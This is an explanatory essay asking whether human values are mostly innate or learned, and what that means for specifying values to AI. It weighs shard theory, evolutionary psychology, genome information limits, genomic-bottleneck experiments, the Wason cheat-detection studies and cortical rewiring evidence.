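# Are human values mostly learned or mostly innate? The evidence, and what it means for specifying values to an AI

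## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Human values are the lasting preferences that lead people to want, approve of or avoid things, from sweet food to honest dealing. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much of these values people inherit and how much they learn from experience and culture. More recently, the question has also come up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Childhood is the only process known to produce human values, so knowing what goes into it would give designers some guidance on what they would have to put into a machine. Some alignment researchers think the genome (a person's full set of DNA) supplies a learning system and some fairly simple rewards, and that the rest comes from experience, which they find encouraging. Many evolutionary psychologists and behaviour geneticists think this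 view of human nature is wrong.

Disapproval of cheating is a useful example. A student who resents a classmate for copying answers has a concept of an exam, knows its rules, can tell copying from permitted collaboration, and feels angry even if the copying costs her nothing. Her concept of an exam must be learned, because exams are too recent for evolution to have built it in. Genes could supply just anger at losing something, pleasure in other people's approval and a habit of watching faces, and a child whose parents scold her for cheating at cards might build the rest from these. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind also contains a dedicated system for detecting cheats, which evolved because people who failed to spot them did badly in exchanges. If they are right, the core of the disapproval is innate, and experience supplies the local rules about exams, queues and tax returns.

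### Prior, reward and value

A *value* is a lasting disposition to want, approve of or avoid something, whether moral, social, bodily or aesthetic. The *innate prior* is what the genome fixes about a learner before it has any experience, including its architecture, its starting state and its bias towards learning some patterns more easily than others. The *reward function*, which is separate from the prior, determines which events count as good or bad for the learner, and so drives what it comes to want. The learner uses reward and experience to build a *learned value function*, an estimate of how good situations and plans are. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, gave the example of dog training in a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The trainer makes a sound before each treat, and eventually the dog finds the sound rewarding in itself. The treat acts through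 the reward function, while the dog's liking for the sound is part of its learned value function.

In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, the reward function, the prior and the learned value function are separate. The reward function for chess has only three values: +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for suffering it and 0 for a draw. The prior is a network architecture with random starting weights. The learned value function is the trained network's evaluation of any position, which takes millions of numbers to store. If the signs of the reward were reversed, the same network with the same starting weights would learn to lose with superhuman skill.

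The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity and write it K(x). A million digits of pi have a short description because a few lines of code will print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. An object's size is therefore a poor guide to its description length. AlphaZero's network is large, but it learned only from games against itself, so anyone with the training code and the random seeds could in principle regenerate it. A child, by contrast, learns from parents, neighbours, a language and a legal system that the genome does not contain, and a program that reproduced the adult's values would have to include whatever parts of these shaped those values. Nobody can compute K exactly in general, and the figures people offer in this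 debate, such as lines of code or numbers of synapses, are stand-ins for it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue that values are mostly learned tend to run three claims together:

- (a) most of the information in an adult's values comes from experience;
- (b) the innate contribution is simple;
- (c) the details of the innate contribution matter little to the result.

Let V be an adult's values, G the innate contribution (prior and reward function together) and E experience. Claim (a) is that K(V | G), the number of bits still needed to specify V once G is known, makes up most of K(V). Claim (b) is that K(G) is small. Claim (c) is that if G were replaced with a somewhat different G′ and E stayed the same, the person would grow up with nearly the same values, or at least values that other people could live with.

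None of these claims implies the next. If an adult's values contained a billion bits of information and a million of those were innate, (a) would hold comfortably, but (b) would fail because a million bits is too much to call simple. AlphaZero's reward function fits on one line, but reversing its sign would train it to lose, so (b) can hold while (c) fails. (c) could also conceivably hold while (b) fails, if the genome specifies elaborate preferences that upbringing then overrides.

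The evidence for each claim therefore needs judging separately. Counts of genes and synapses are evidence about (a), but they don't show whether a small change to the innate part would spoil the result. To test (c), researchers have to find people or animals, or build artificial learners, whose innate part differs, and see what values they develop. Testing (b) requires an inventory of the innate part, which nobody has yet.

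### How the debate developed

The view that the learning theorists argue against took shape around 1990, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby began to popularise their programme in evolutionary psychology. They start from the adaptive problems that human ancestors faced and look for a mental mechanism that solves each one. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), by Jacob Cannell, quotes a passage from this school that describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", including programs for face recognition, foraging, mate choice and predator vigilance. Philosophers call the general thesis massive modularity. According to Cannell, who opposes it, the role of learning in this thesis is mainly to tune the evolved programs and feed them data.

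Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, drew on this programme in essays for the blog Overcoming Bias that later became part of the forum LessWrong. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from November 2007, addresses why natural selection, which favours only the spread of genes, did not make people value that spread for its own sake. Nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness, and people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Yudkowsky argues that selection produced many separate desires, each of which tended to go with reproduction in the past, and that there is no reason to expect them to reduce to anything simple.

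In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky applied this to AI. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) His best-known example is a civilisation that has every human value except boredom, and so may find one excellent experience and replay it for ever. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to his friend. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) made the case to an academic audience and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail.

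Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, states the thesis more fully and breaks it into parts. It claims that human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates, that attempts to reduce them to one principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's did with pleasure, and that small errors in specifying them lose most of the value. The argument that values can't be compressed is partly statistical. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and Arbital puts the share that can be compressed to 990 bytes at below one in 1,024. The actual share is far smaller, about one in 2⁸⁰, because ten bytes are eighty bits. But the calculation applies to random strings, and human values came from a particular process with its own regularities, so it supports little more than a starting presumption that values can't be compressed.

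Yudkowsky's thesis is about K(V), the complexity of the finished values, not the source of that complexity, so someone can accept it and still believe that nearly all of the complexity comes from experience. The thesis also makes an explicit exception for what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, in which the AI learns what people want by studying them. Fragility doesn't contradict claim (c) outright either, because it is about errors in the final specification, while (c) is about changes at the start of development, which later learning might or might not compensate for.

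Cannell's 2015 essay attacked the evolutionary psychology behind Yudkowsky's view. He proposed that the brain is a universal learning machine, defined by a prior, an initial utility function and a general learning algorithm. He expected the prior to contain far fewer bits than the model the machine learns. His evidence came from neuroscience, including experiments in which one region of cortex took over another's work, and from the sudden success of deep learning. He thought people learn not only skills like arithmetic but also courtship strategies and how to tell attractive mates from unattractive ones, which are values in the ordinary sense. He still counted as innate the learning machinery, a reward system that he called "somewhat complicated", a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

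### Shard theory

In 2022 Pope and Alex Turner turned this family of ideas into an account of values specifically. Turner was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Their main essay appeared that September, after a summer of shorter posts. The theory is named after its unit, the shard, a "contextually activated" influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) works through the example of a friend's smile:

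1. A person sees her friend smile, and her brain's reward centre responds.
2. The brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke.
3. Those thoughts become stronger, and generalise to similar occasions.
4. After many repetitions she has a friendship shard, which pushes her towards her friends' company whenever the situation brings them to mind.

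In this example, the genome supplies a response to smiles and a rule for assigning credit, but nothing about friendship. Pope and Turner therefore describe values as "shaped by and bootstrapped from crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", in the sentence that drew most of the later criticism. They assume that most of the brain's circuits learn from scratch, starting with no useful content, and that the brain learns both by predicting its sensory input and by reinforcement. Turner also argued that genes cannot attach a value directly to a concept, such as death, that the brain will form only later. David Udell's August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, widens the programme to cover how any reinforcement learner's schedule of rewards relates to the values it ends up with.

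*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further in the same direction, describing values as primarily linguistic concepts. On this account, people learn these concepts without needing reward, and the concepts then become tied to behaviour through associations with low-level reward signals. The author warns that the essay goes well beyond the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

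The shard theorists' case for claim (c) has rested largely on thought experiments. In the forum discussion *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one contributor imagines a version of you who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped, and expects that the two of you would mostly get along fine. Crediting Pope, the contributor argues that human values result from bargaining among many fairly simple circuits, so changing the strength of one circuit shifts the bargain without wrecking it. But this is a gentle test, because the swap leaves every reward that concerns other people unchanged. A child who found other people's distress rewarding would be a much harder case, and it is less intuitive that the two of you would get along.

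Pope's advice to AI designers is also slightly at odds with (c). On AXRP he recommended that an AI form its values through a process as close as possible to the human one, because nobody can list everything that people value and copying the process might carry over values that nobody thought to list. If the innate details hardly mattered, there would be less need to copy the process closely. But he may have meant the general learning process and not the particular rewards.

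### The charge of a blank slate

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied in October 2022 with *The heritability of human values*. He accused Pope and Turner of reviving the blank slate, the doctrine that the mind starts out empty and is filled by upbringing and society. He granted that no credible version of the doctrine treats the mind as completely blank, since even the behaviourists allowed for a few innate rewards such as sweetness. But he objected that shard theory's list of innate rewards is just as short, and he cited against it twin studies in which genetic differences correlate with differences in political, religious and moral values.

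In the exchange that followed, Miller distinguished two senses of the term. A *mechanistic* blank slate is a view about how brains develop, and he thought shard theory was only partly that. A *functional* blank slate ignores what a trait evolved to do, and he thought this sense fitted shard theory better. He also raised a point from Cosmides and Tooby that bears directly on claim (a). The genome can "offload" information onto the environment, so it need not specify how objects move if every child will grow up among objects that obey the same physics. Counted in bits, that information comes from experience. Miller replied that a lung also needs oxygen to grow properly, and nobody says that lungs learn their structure from the air. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about development and still disagree about (a), depending on whether they count what every human environment provides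 as learned.

In their replies, Pope and Turner conceded more to genes than Miller had expected. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in any trait, including values, and wrote that shard theory was a claim about how genes can act. But explaining half of the variation between people is different from supplying half of the information in a person. Two neighbours may have learned nearly all the same things and differ mostly for genetic reasons. Turner agreed that evolution can select for minds that tend to care more about their own group. He denied only that the genome can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death.

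Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, objected to the word "crude". Pope says shard theory inherits much of its neuroscience from him. Byrnes thinks that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". A person may like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things, and there are not 5,000 genes for them. He guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions. These guesses show how someone can hold (a) firmly and (b) only in a relative sense. On (c) he is close to Miller. His example is Alice, whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who grows up sheltered from them. She is not authoritarian as a child, but when she meets the arguments as an adult, they appeal to her.

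Nobody in this dispute holds a pure blank slate view or pure genetic determinism. Miller, for example, calls it obvious that the genome has too little room to specify every synapse. The positions differ from claim to claim, and some of the entries below are inferences from what each writer says about related questions.

| | (a) Most information comes from experience | (b) The innate part is simple | (c) Its details matter little |
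|---|---|---|---|
| Tooby and Cosmides | Doubt it; experience mainly tunes evolved programs | Reject it | Reject it by implication |
| Yudkowsky | His thesis leaves it open | Leans against it; evolution left many separate desires | Rejects it for an AI's final goals; his thesis leaves childhood open |
| Cannell | Accepts it | Accepts it for the prior, less so for the reward system | Allows that inherited settings can have large effects |
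| Pope and Turner | Accept it | Accept it, with some hardwired reflexes and biases added | Lean towards it for modest changes |
| Byrnes | Accepts it | Accepts it only relative to adult desires | Rejects it; the reward function plays "a huge role" |
| Miller | Grants the limit on genetic information, disputes the word "learned" | Rejects it | Rejects it; genetic differences reach adult values |

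## How much information the genome can carry

Everyone in the dispute over shard theory accepts that the genome is too small to specify every connection in an adult brain, but they disagree about what this implies. Cannell, commenting on Miller's essay, called it a physical fact that most cognitive complexity is learned. The arithmetic behind this claim is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

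### Genes against synapses

DNA has four letters, so each one carries at most 2 bits. In *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022), the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium counted 3.055 billion letters without the Y chromosome, and the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. The genome can therefore carry at most 6.2 billion bits, or 0.78 GB. Everyone inherits two copies, but they are so nearly identical that the second adds little. A figure of 4 GB has circulated in forum discussion of human values, but it is about five times too high. The genome would take up only 3.1 GB even if each letter were stored as a whole byte.

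Most of this sequence can mutate without harm, so the functional part is much smaller. Biologists can estimate its size by comparing species, since letters that matter change less over millions of years. In *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, Ponting (2023) reviews a comparison of 240 mammals which found that selection has constrained at least 332 million letters, or 11.6 per cent of the human genome, up from an earlier estimate of 253 million. Biologists can also look at variation among living people, where harmful variants tend to stay rare. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use this method to infer that mutations do harm in about 7 to 9 per cent of the DNA that does not code for proteins. Protein-coding DNA adds only about another 1 per cent. These estimates come to roughly 60 to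 85 MB, which includes the instructions for building the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

An adult brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing just one bit for each would take 12.5 TB, about 16,000 times the information capacity of the whole genome and at least 150,000 times that of its functional part. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, finds a larger gap by counting the bits needed to record where each synapse goes. Picking one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. His own figures give a factor of about 600,000, slightly less than that, or more than five million if only functional DNA counts.

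A genome can have room for a full description of a very small brain's wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of the worm's connections would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to hold a full table of the human brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them instead.

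### What the limit applies to

Rules can be much shorter than the things they build. Zador's simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which wires a grid of any size. The genome's 0.78 GB therefore limits description length, but the brain that grows from it can be far larger and more intricate. A commenter on Miller's essay raised this objection to the claim that a genome of 3 billion letters must leave most of the brain to learning. The commenter pointed out that a program of a few gigabytes can specify many more gigabytes of meaningful data, provided that the data's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's.

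The limit also assumes a normal environment. Let E be everything a person experiences and N the random events of her development. Together with her genome, these determine her values V, so

K(V | E, N) ≤ 6.2 billion bits + c,

where c covers the machinery of the egg cell that reads the DNA. Given E and N, the genome is enough to complete the description of her values. Without them it isn't, which is why the genome's size alone can't tell an AI designer how much to specify.

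The 12.5 TB is also a capacity, and nobody knows how much of it a lifetime fills. To fill all 10¹⁴ bits from experience by age 30, a person would have to retain about 100,000 new bits every second, even while asleep. Some of the brain's structure may also be like AlphaZero's network, which takes a lot of storage but has a short description. So the ratio of synapses to DNA does not give the ratio of learned to innate information, let alone the ratio for values.

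The limit also doesn't establish claim (b), that the innate part of human values is simple. Suppose the innate reward function took 5,000 lines of code, in keeping with Byrnes's guess of thousands, at 40 bytes a line. That is 200 KB, which is under 0.03 per cent of the raw genome and about 0.3 per cent of the functional part. A function a hundred times as long would take 20 MB. It would compete for space with everything else the genome has to encode, but it would still fit. Lines of code are a loose measure of what DNA encodes, and room for elaborate innate values is not evidence that people have them.

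### Innate skill from a small genome

Zador introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between genes and synapses, and he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Cannell's. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth and colts walk within hours, which leaves little time for learning. Deer mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Some of his examples, such as a rat's aversion to fox urine, are values in the sense used here. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an even clearer case of innate behaviour. Experimenters blocked all neuronal activity in developing fish, and when they let it resume, the fish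 could immediately swim and respond properly to what they saw.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. A species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, other things being equal. But conditions often vary, and then learning helps. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador calls humans an outlier because they take so long to mature, so evidence from spiders and colts applies only weakly to human values.

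Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested whether a small genome could in fact produce a skilled network. They used a large "p-network", which performs a task, and a much smaller "g-network", which plays the part of the genome. The procedure for recognising handwritten digits went as follows:

1. Each neuron in the p-network has a ten-digit binary label, a rough analogue of the molecules on a cell's surface.
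2. The p-network starts with random connection strengths and trains briefly on the task.
3. The g-network learns to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons that it joins.
4. The g-network's predictions become the p-network's new starting strengths, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

The g-network is too small to memorise the connections, so it has to find patterns in them. Shuvaev and colleagues then measured how well the p-network performed before any further training.

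| Task | Compression | Before training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | up to about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | about twice the untrained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | runs, often by odd methods |

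A random network gets about 10 per cent right on either image task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the g-network had captured how the connections were arranged as well as their typical sizes. In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced runners that tumbled or slid on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity.

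This answers one version of the capacity argument. A genome that can't list the synapses can still produce a network that starts with useful content, so the claim that the cortex learns from scratch needs other evidence. But each network in the experiments had only one task and was compressed far less than the 16,000-fold or more that a human genome would need. Compression might improve with scale, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody has shown this for anything like a human's range of skills. In the experiments, compression did not make the photograph network learn any faster afterwards, and starting from the digit network slightly slowed learning to classify clothes.

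Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is biologically unrealistic, because the genome copies what the network learned during its life, as in Lamarck's theory of evolution. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed this shortcut. They selected networks by their performance after a short period of training, but passed on the connection strengths from before it. After 2,000 generations, their networks were initially no better at balancing a pole than untrained ones. In a second task, associating items with their attributes, 4,000 generations of selection cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The journal eLife assessed their evidence as "incomplete", and their genome stored every connection, so it had no bottleneck. Still, the results suggest that evolution might leave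 a newborn with few skills but a strong readiness to acquire particular ones, in which case judging by the newborn's performance alone would underestimate the innate prior.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied how the bottleneck scales, using a g-network to generate only the links between the modules of a memory network. The memory network's hardest task was to track whether the last *n* binary digits added up to an odd or even number. As *n* increased, the number of parameters to train stayed nearly constant, whereas direct training needed more parameters for each increase. The generated links also withstood random disturbance better when the modules were small. So part of a network's wiring can grow without its genome growing to match, at least when the parts repeat.

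### Developmental noise

Some of the information in a brain comes from neither genes nor experience. Neural development is partly random, so one genome can produce many different wirings. Lachi and colleagues added this randomness to a model of the bottleneck. Their model genome sorts neurons into types and stores only the average and spread of connection strengths between each pair of types. Each individual then draws its own connections at random. On the digit and photograph tasks, the exact g-network did better at low compression, but the random one did better at high compression. They also drew 100 networks from one genome to control a simulated four-legged body, and some moved far better than others. They think such variety could help a population in unpredictable conditions, because at least some individuals would suit the conditions that arose.

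Claim (a) needs a small correction, because some of the bits that the innate contribution leaves unspecified may describe accidents of development rather than anything learned. We don't know how many do. An exact description of a brain's wiring probably includes an enormous amount of chance detail, most of which may not affect what the person wants. But a chance difference in temperament might take only a few bits to describe and still change much of what the person later values.

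### Relying on the environment

Tooby and Cosmides point out that genes can "offload" information onto the environment, which creates a different problem for the count. Miller applies this point to recurring patterns in social and sexual life as well as to physics. If every child meets these patterns, children will reliably develop some of the same values even though the genome doesn't describe those values.

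Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the word is used. In neural-network research, as Zador explains, learning means extracting regularities from data and storing them in a network's parameters, while in neuroscience and psychology it means a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. A child who finds out from dropped cups how objects fall has learned it in both senses, even if every other child does too. Miller resists the word because calling a trait such as jealousy learned tends to stop people asking what it evolved for. That is a fair complaint about research habits, but it doesn't settle where the information came from, because natural selection can favour a brain that reliably learns something.

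Miller's comparison with lungs suggests a better test, which is whether changing the environment would merely disrupt a value's development or would produce a different value to match. The wrong mixture of gases damages a growing lung, whereas a child who grows up among Finnish speakers speaks Finnish. If the value would change to match the environment, the environment supplied its content, and the value counts as learned even if normal development depends on that input. Many cases are mixed. Zador's example is the rat's place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Pups form them the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency is innate, but which cell marks which spot depends on the place. The test is hardest to apply to the social patterns Miller has in mind, because nobody could ethically raise children without them, and if they occur in every society,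 comparing societies won't separate the two cases either.

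## The dispute over evolved mental modules

The genome has room for elaborate innate preferences, and on Tooby and Cosmides's massively modular view of the mind, it specifies many of them. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they compare the mind to a personal computer that comes with a word processor, a spreadsheet and an address book. They put the number of evolved circuits in the thousands, and they regard jealousy, friendship and beauty as "cultural elaborations of universal features of the human mind". If they are right, claim (b) is harder to defend, because each of these circuits adds to the innate part of human values.

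Proponents of evolved modules accept that people learn. A brain needs some unlearned machinery before it can learn anything, so for them the useful question is how specialised that machinery is. They also expect that some of it may appear only after birth, as teeth do, without being learned.

### Why a general learner might fail

Cosmides and Tooby argue partly from engineering. A heart pumps blood and a liver removes poisons, and neither can do what the other does. They expect mental problems to need separate solutions too. They suggest that a woman who chose a mate by the standards she uses for food might end up with a huge chocolate bar.

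A learner with no built-in expectations also faces too many possibilities. Suppose an animal describes each situation by five yes-or-no cues, such as whether something is large or moving, and has to learn which situations are dangerous. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations and 2³², or over four billion, ways of sorting them into safe and dangerous. After the animal has learned whether ten situations are dangerous, there are still 2²², or about four million, ways of sorting the other 22. Real scenes have far more than five cues, and an animal may not survive many mistakes.

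The argument that bears most directly on values is that a learner can't discover what to want from experience. People and dung flies can both smell dung, but people recoil from it and female flies lay their eggs in it. Nothing in the smell makes either response the right one. Individuals can't learn the right response from its results either, because many effects on reproduction are too subtle to notice within a lifetime.

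Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, concludes that evolution must have supplied many separate systems for generating desires. One of his examples is a prediction by the biologists Robert Trivers and Dan Willard. They argued that in some species mothers in poor condition should favour daughters and those in good condition should favour sons, because males vary more in how many offspring they have. No mother reasons this way, so the preference, if it exists, would have to come from an evolved mechanism. Carruthers cites American data on breastfeeding and the spacing of births in support, but Keller, Nesse and Hofferth found no such effect when they re-examined American parents in 2001.

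These arguments show that a learner needs built-in constraints, but not what kind. In the example with five cues, a preference for rules that depend on a single cue would cut the four billion candidates to ten without any knowledge of predators. Woodward and Cowie's *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* lists other constraints that are much weaker than an innate theory, including biases in attention, the order in which abilities mature, and rewards that encourage some behaviours over others. Rewards are enough to answer the point about dung flies, because a creature that finds the smell of dung unpleasant will learn to avoid it.

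Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, separate mechanisms from the information they use. A general-purpose mechanism could draw on innate information about a particular problem, such as what snakes look like. Judging by the artificial intelligence of their day, they thought such a design might have solved our ancestors' problems, but more specialised designs would have outcompeted it. General learning methods have since overtaken hand-designed systems in vision, speech and many games, which weakens that argument. But these methods usually learn from far more data than a child receives, so a child may still start with more innate help.

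Whether evolution favours specialised modules also depends on the environment. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that the climate and social life of early hominids were highly unstable, which would have favoured flexible learning. In the master's thesis *Darwinian Domain-Generality*, Lundie (2017) argues that evolutionary theory favours a partly general-purpose mind, because some selection pressures came from inside the organism rather than from particular external threats.

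### Catching cheats with four cards

In their best-known experiments, Cosmides and Tooby looked for a dedicated system for detecting cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. They used the Wason selection task, a puzzle about if-then rules.

In one version the rule is "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway." Each of four cards shows one person's destination on one side and means of transport on the other. The visible sides read Boston, Arlington, subway and cab, and the subject has to choose the cards that could reveal a violation. The answer is Boston and cab, because only someone who went to Boston without taking the subway breaks the rule. Fewer than 25 per cent of people choose these two, and training in logic barely helps.

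When the rule is a social contract, which allows a benefit only to those who meet a requirement, 65 to 80 per cent of people succeed, even when the rule is bizarre. If the rule is that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his chest, people readily check the man who ate cassava and the man with no tattoo. Cosmides and Tooby report the same pattern in the United States, several European countries and Hong Kong, and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

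Perhaps a social setting simply helps people think logically. To test this, experimenters reversed the two halves of the rule. In the example below, a seller might cheat a buyer who has offered $10 for a watch.

| Rule | Cards that logic requires | Cards that expose a cheating seller | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the seller gets $10, he hands over the watch | got $10; kept the watch | got $10; kept the watch | got $10; kept the watch |
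| If the seller hands over the watch, he gets $10 | handed over the watch; did not get $10 | got $10; kept the watch | got $10; kept the watch |

With the reversed rule, people give an answer that is logically wrong but right for catching a cheat, so better logical reasoning can't explain their choice. Familiarity can't explain the cassava result, since the tattoo rule was new to the subjects.

A rival explanation that is harder to dismiss comes from Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, who proposed that people learn a general schema for permissions, covering any rule of the form "if you do this, you must first meet that condition". Cosmides and Tooby reply that people are worse at detecting violations when these would be innocent mistakes from which nobody profits, even though the rule still grants a permission. But people also do well on safety rules, where nobody is cheating. Evolutionary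 psychologists attribute this to a separate system for hazards, and Carruthers cites evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about social contracts while sparing reasoning about danger. A sceptic may object that evolutionary psychologists add a new module whenever the existing ones fail to explain the data.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two kinds of rule differ in logic as well as in content. The Boston rule describes what people do, so one cab ride to Boston would make it false, whereas the tattoo rule tells people what to do and still applies when someone breaks it. Checking whether people obey a rule may be easier than checking whether a rule is true, whatever the subject. Cosmides and Tooby say experiments have ruled out the logic of obligation as an explanation, and their results on innocent mistakes do count against it. However, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and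 Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that most people could solve even purely descriptive versions with suitable wording, so success on the task doesn't require a cheat detector.

Even if people do have a special talent for catching cheats, they might have learned it. Woodward and Cowie point out that the card results show that people reason differently about exchange, but not that they do so using a separate, genetically specified mechanism. Adults everywhere have years of experience with favours and broken promises, so similar results in Boston and the Amazon fit learning about as well as they fit inheritance.

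### What counts as a module

Part of the dispute comes from the word "module". Fodor gave it a technical meaning in 1983, and Lundie lists the nine features he proposed, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed location in the brain. The most disputed feature is encapsulation, meaning that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor thought perception works this way but reasoning can't, because anything a person knows may matter to a decision. Woodward and Cowie use this point to argue against massive modularity. If many encapsulated modules produce suggestions, something has to judge which suggestions matter, and a system that could do so would be the general reasoner that the theory was supposed to replace.

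Some experiments do point to encapsulation outside ordinary perception. Carruthers describes rats that are shown where food is in a rectangular box and then disoriented. They search equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same geometry, and ignore strong scents or patterns that would distinguish the two. Children under about six behave in much the same way in a room with one coloured wall, as do adults who have to repeat continuous speech while they search.

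Most evolutionary psychologists, though, no longer insist that modules are sealed off from the rest of the mind. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban argued in 2006 that a system needs only a specialised function to count as a module, and that it may be spread widely across the brain. Louise Barrett, Pollet and Stulp accept this point in *From computers to cultivation* (2014), although they criticise evolutionary psychology on other grounds. Carruthers also starts from a weak, everyday sense of "module". His modules can share parts, and many are systems for learning.

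The weak claim, that modules are specialised but need not be sealed off, answers objections based on how interconnected the brain is. Woodward and Cowie cite a map of the macaque's visual system with 32 areas and 197 links between them, about 40 per cent of the possible number. That many links are hard to reconcile with sealed modules but are compatible with specialised ones. Woodward and Cowie reply that the weak claim is uncontroversial and uninteresting, and that its defenders tend to move from it to stronger claims, as if a system that brain damage can disable separately must also be sealed off, innate and separately evolved.

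Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, would drop the term "modularity" altogether. They think the two sides have been describing the mind at different levels. In everyday terms, a person thinks and decides, and modules are the parts of her mind that run without her. But to a scientist who studies mechanisms, there is no extra person inside the head, so her thinking and deciding must also consist of mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz acknowledge the complaint that this replaces the original claim with a banal one. The term is still in use, and Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, places massive modularity at the centre of the disagreement.

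Their proposal may remove some confusion, but it doesn't help much in explaining where values come from, because an adult could have thousands of specialised mechanisms and have learned most of them.

### Rewired brains

Cannell's case for a learned mind is based on evidence that regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, become specialised because of the input they receive. The cortex has much the same layered structure throughout, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* compares its regions to general-purpose chips that experience configures.

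In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported on ferrets in which surgery had rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex. That region developed cells tuned to the orientation of edges, as visual cortex normally does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Something similar happens in humans without surgery. People blind from birth use visual cortex to read Braille, and deaf people use auditory cortex for sign language. Cannell also cites brain scans of blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in visual cortex.

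He also cites the success of artificial networks, in which similar learning methods produce a vision system from images and a speech recogniser from speech. Some features these networks learn resemble those in the cortex. Cannell called the biological evidence decisive against innate, task-specific circuitry, "at least for the cortex". Woodward and Cowie draw a similar conclusion about cheater detection, because they find it hard to see how such adaptable tissue could hold innate representations for one job.

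A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that specialised regions lie in roughly the same places in different people, and even in different species, and that damage to them can cause lasting, very specific problems, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell answered that destroying hardware also destroys any learned software running on it. This explains the effects of damage but not the consistent locations. Those might follow from the fixed routes by which signals reach the cortex, but then the genome specifies at least the routes.

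Tamar Makin and John Krakauer question the standard reading of such cases more broadly in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They argue that the brain usually strengthens inputs and abilities a region already had rather than giving it a new function. The ferret experiment also swapped one sense for another, so it is weaker evidence about how people come to reason about friends and enemies.

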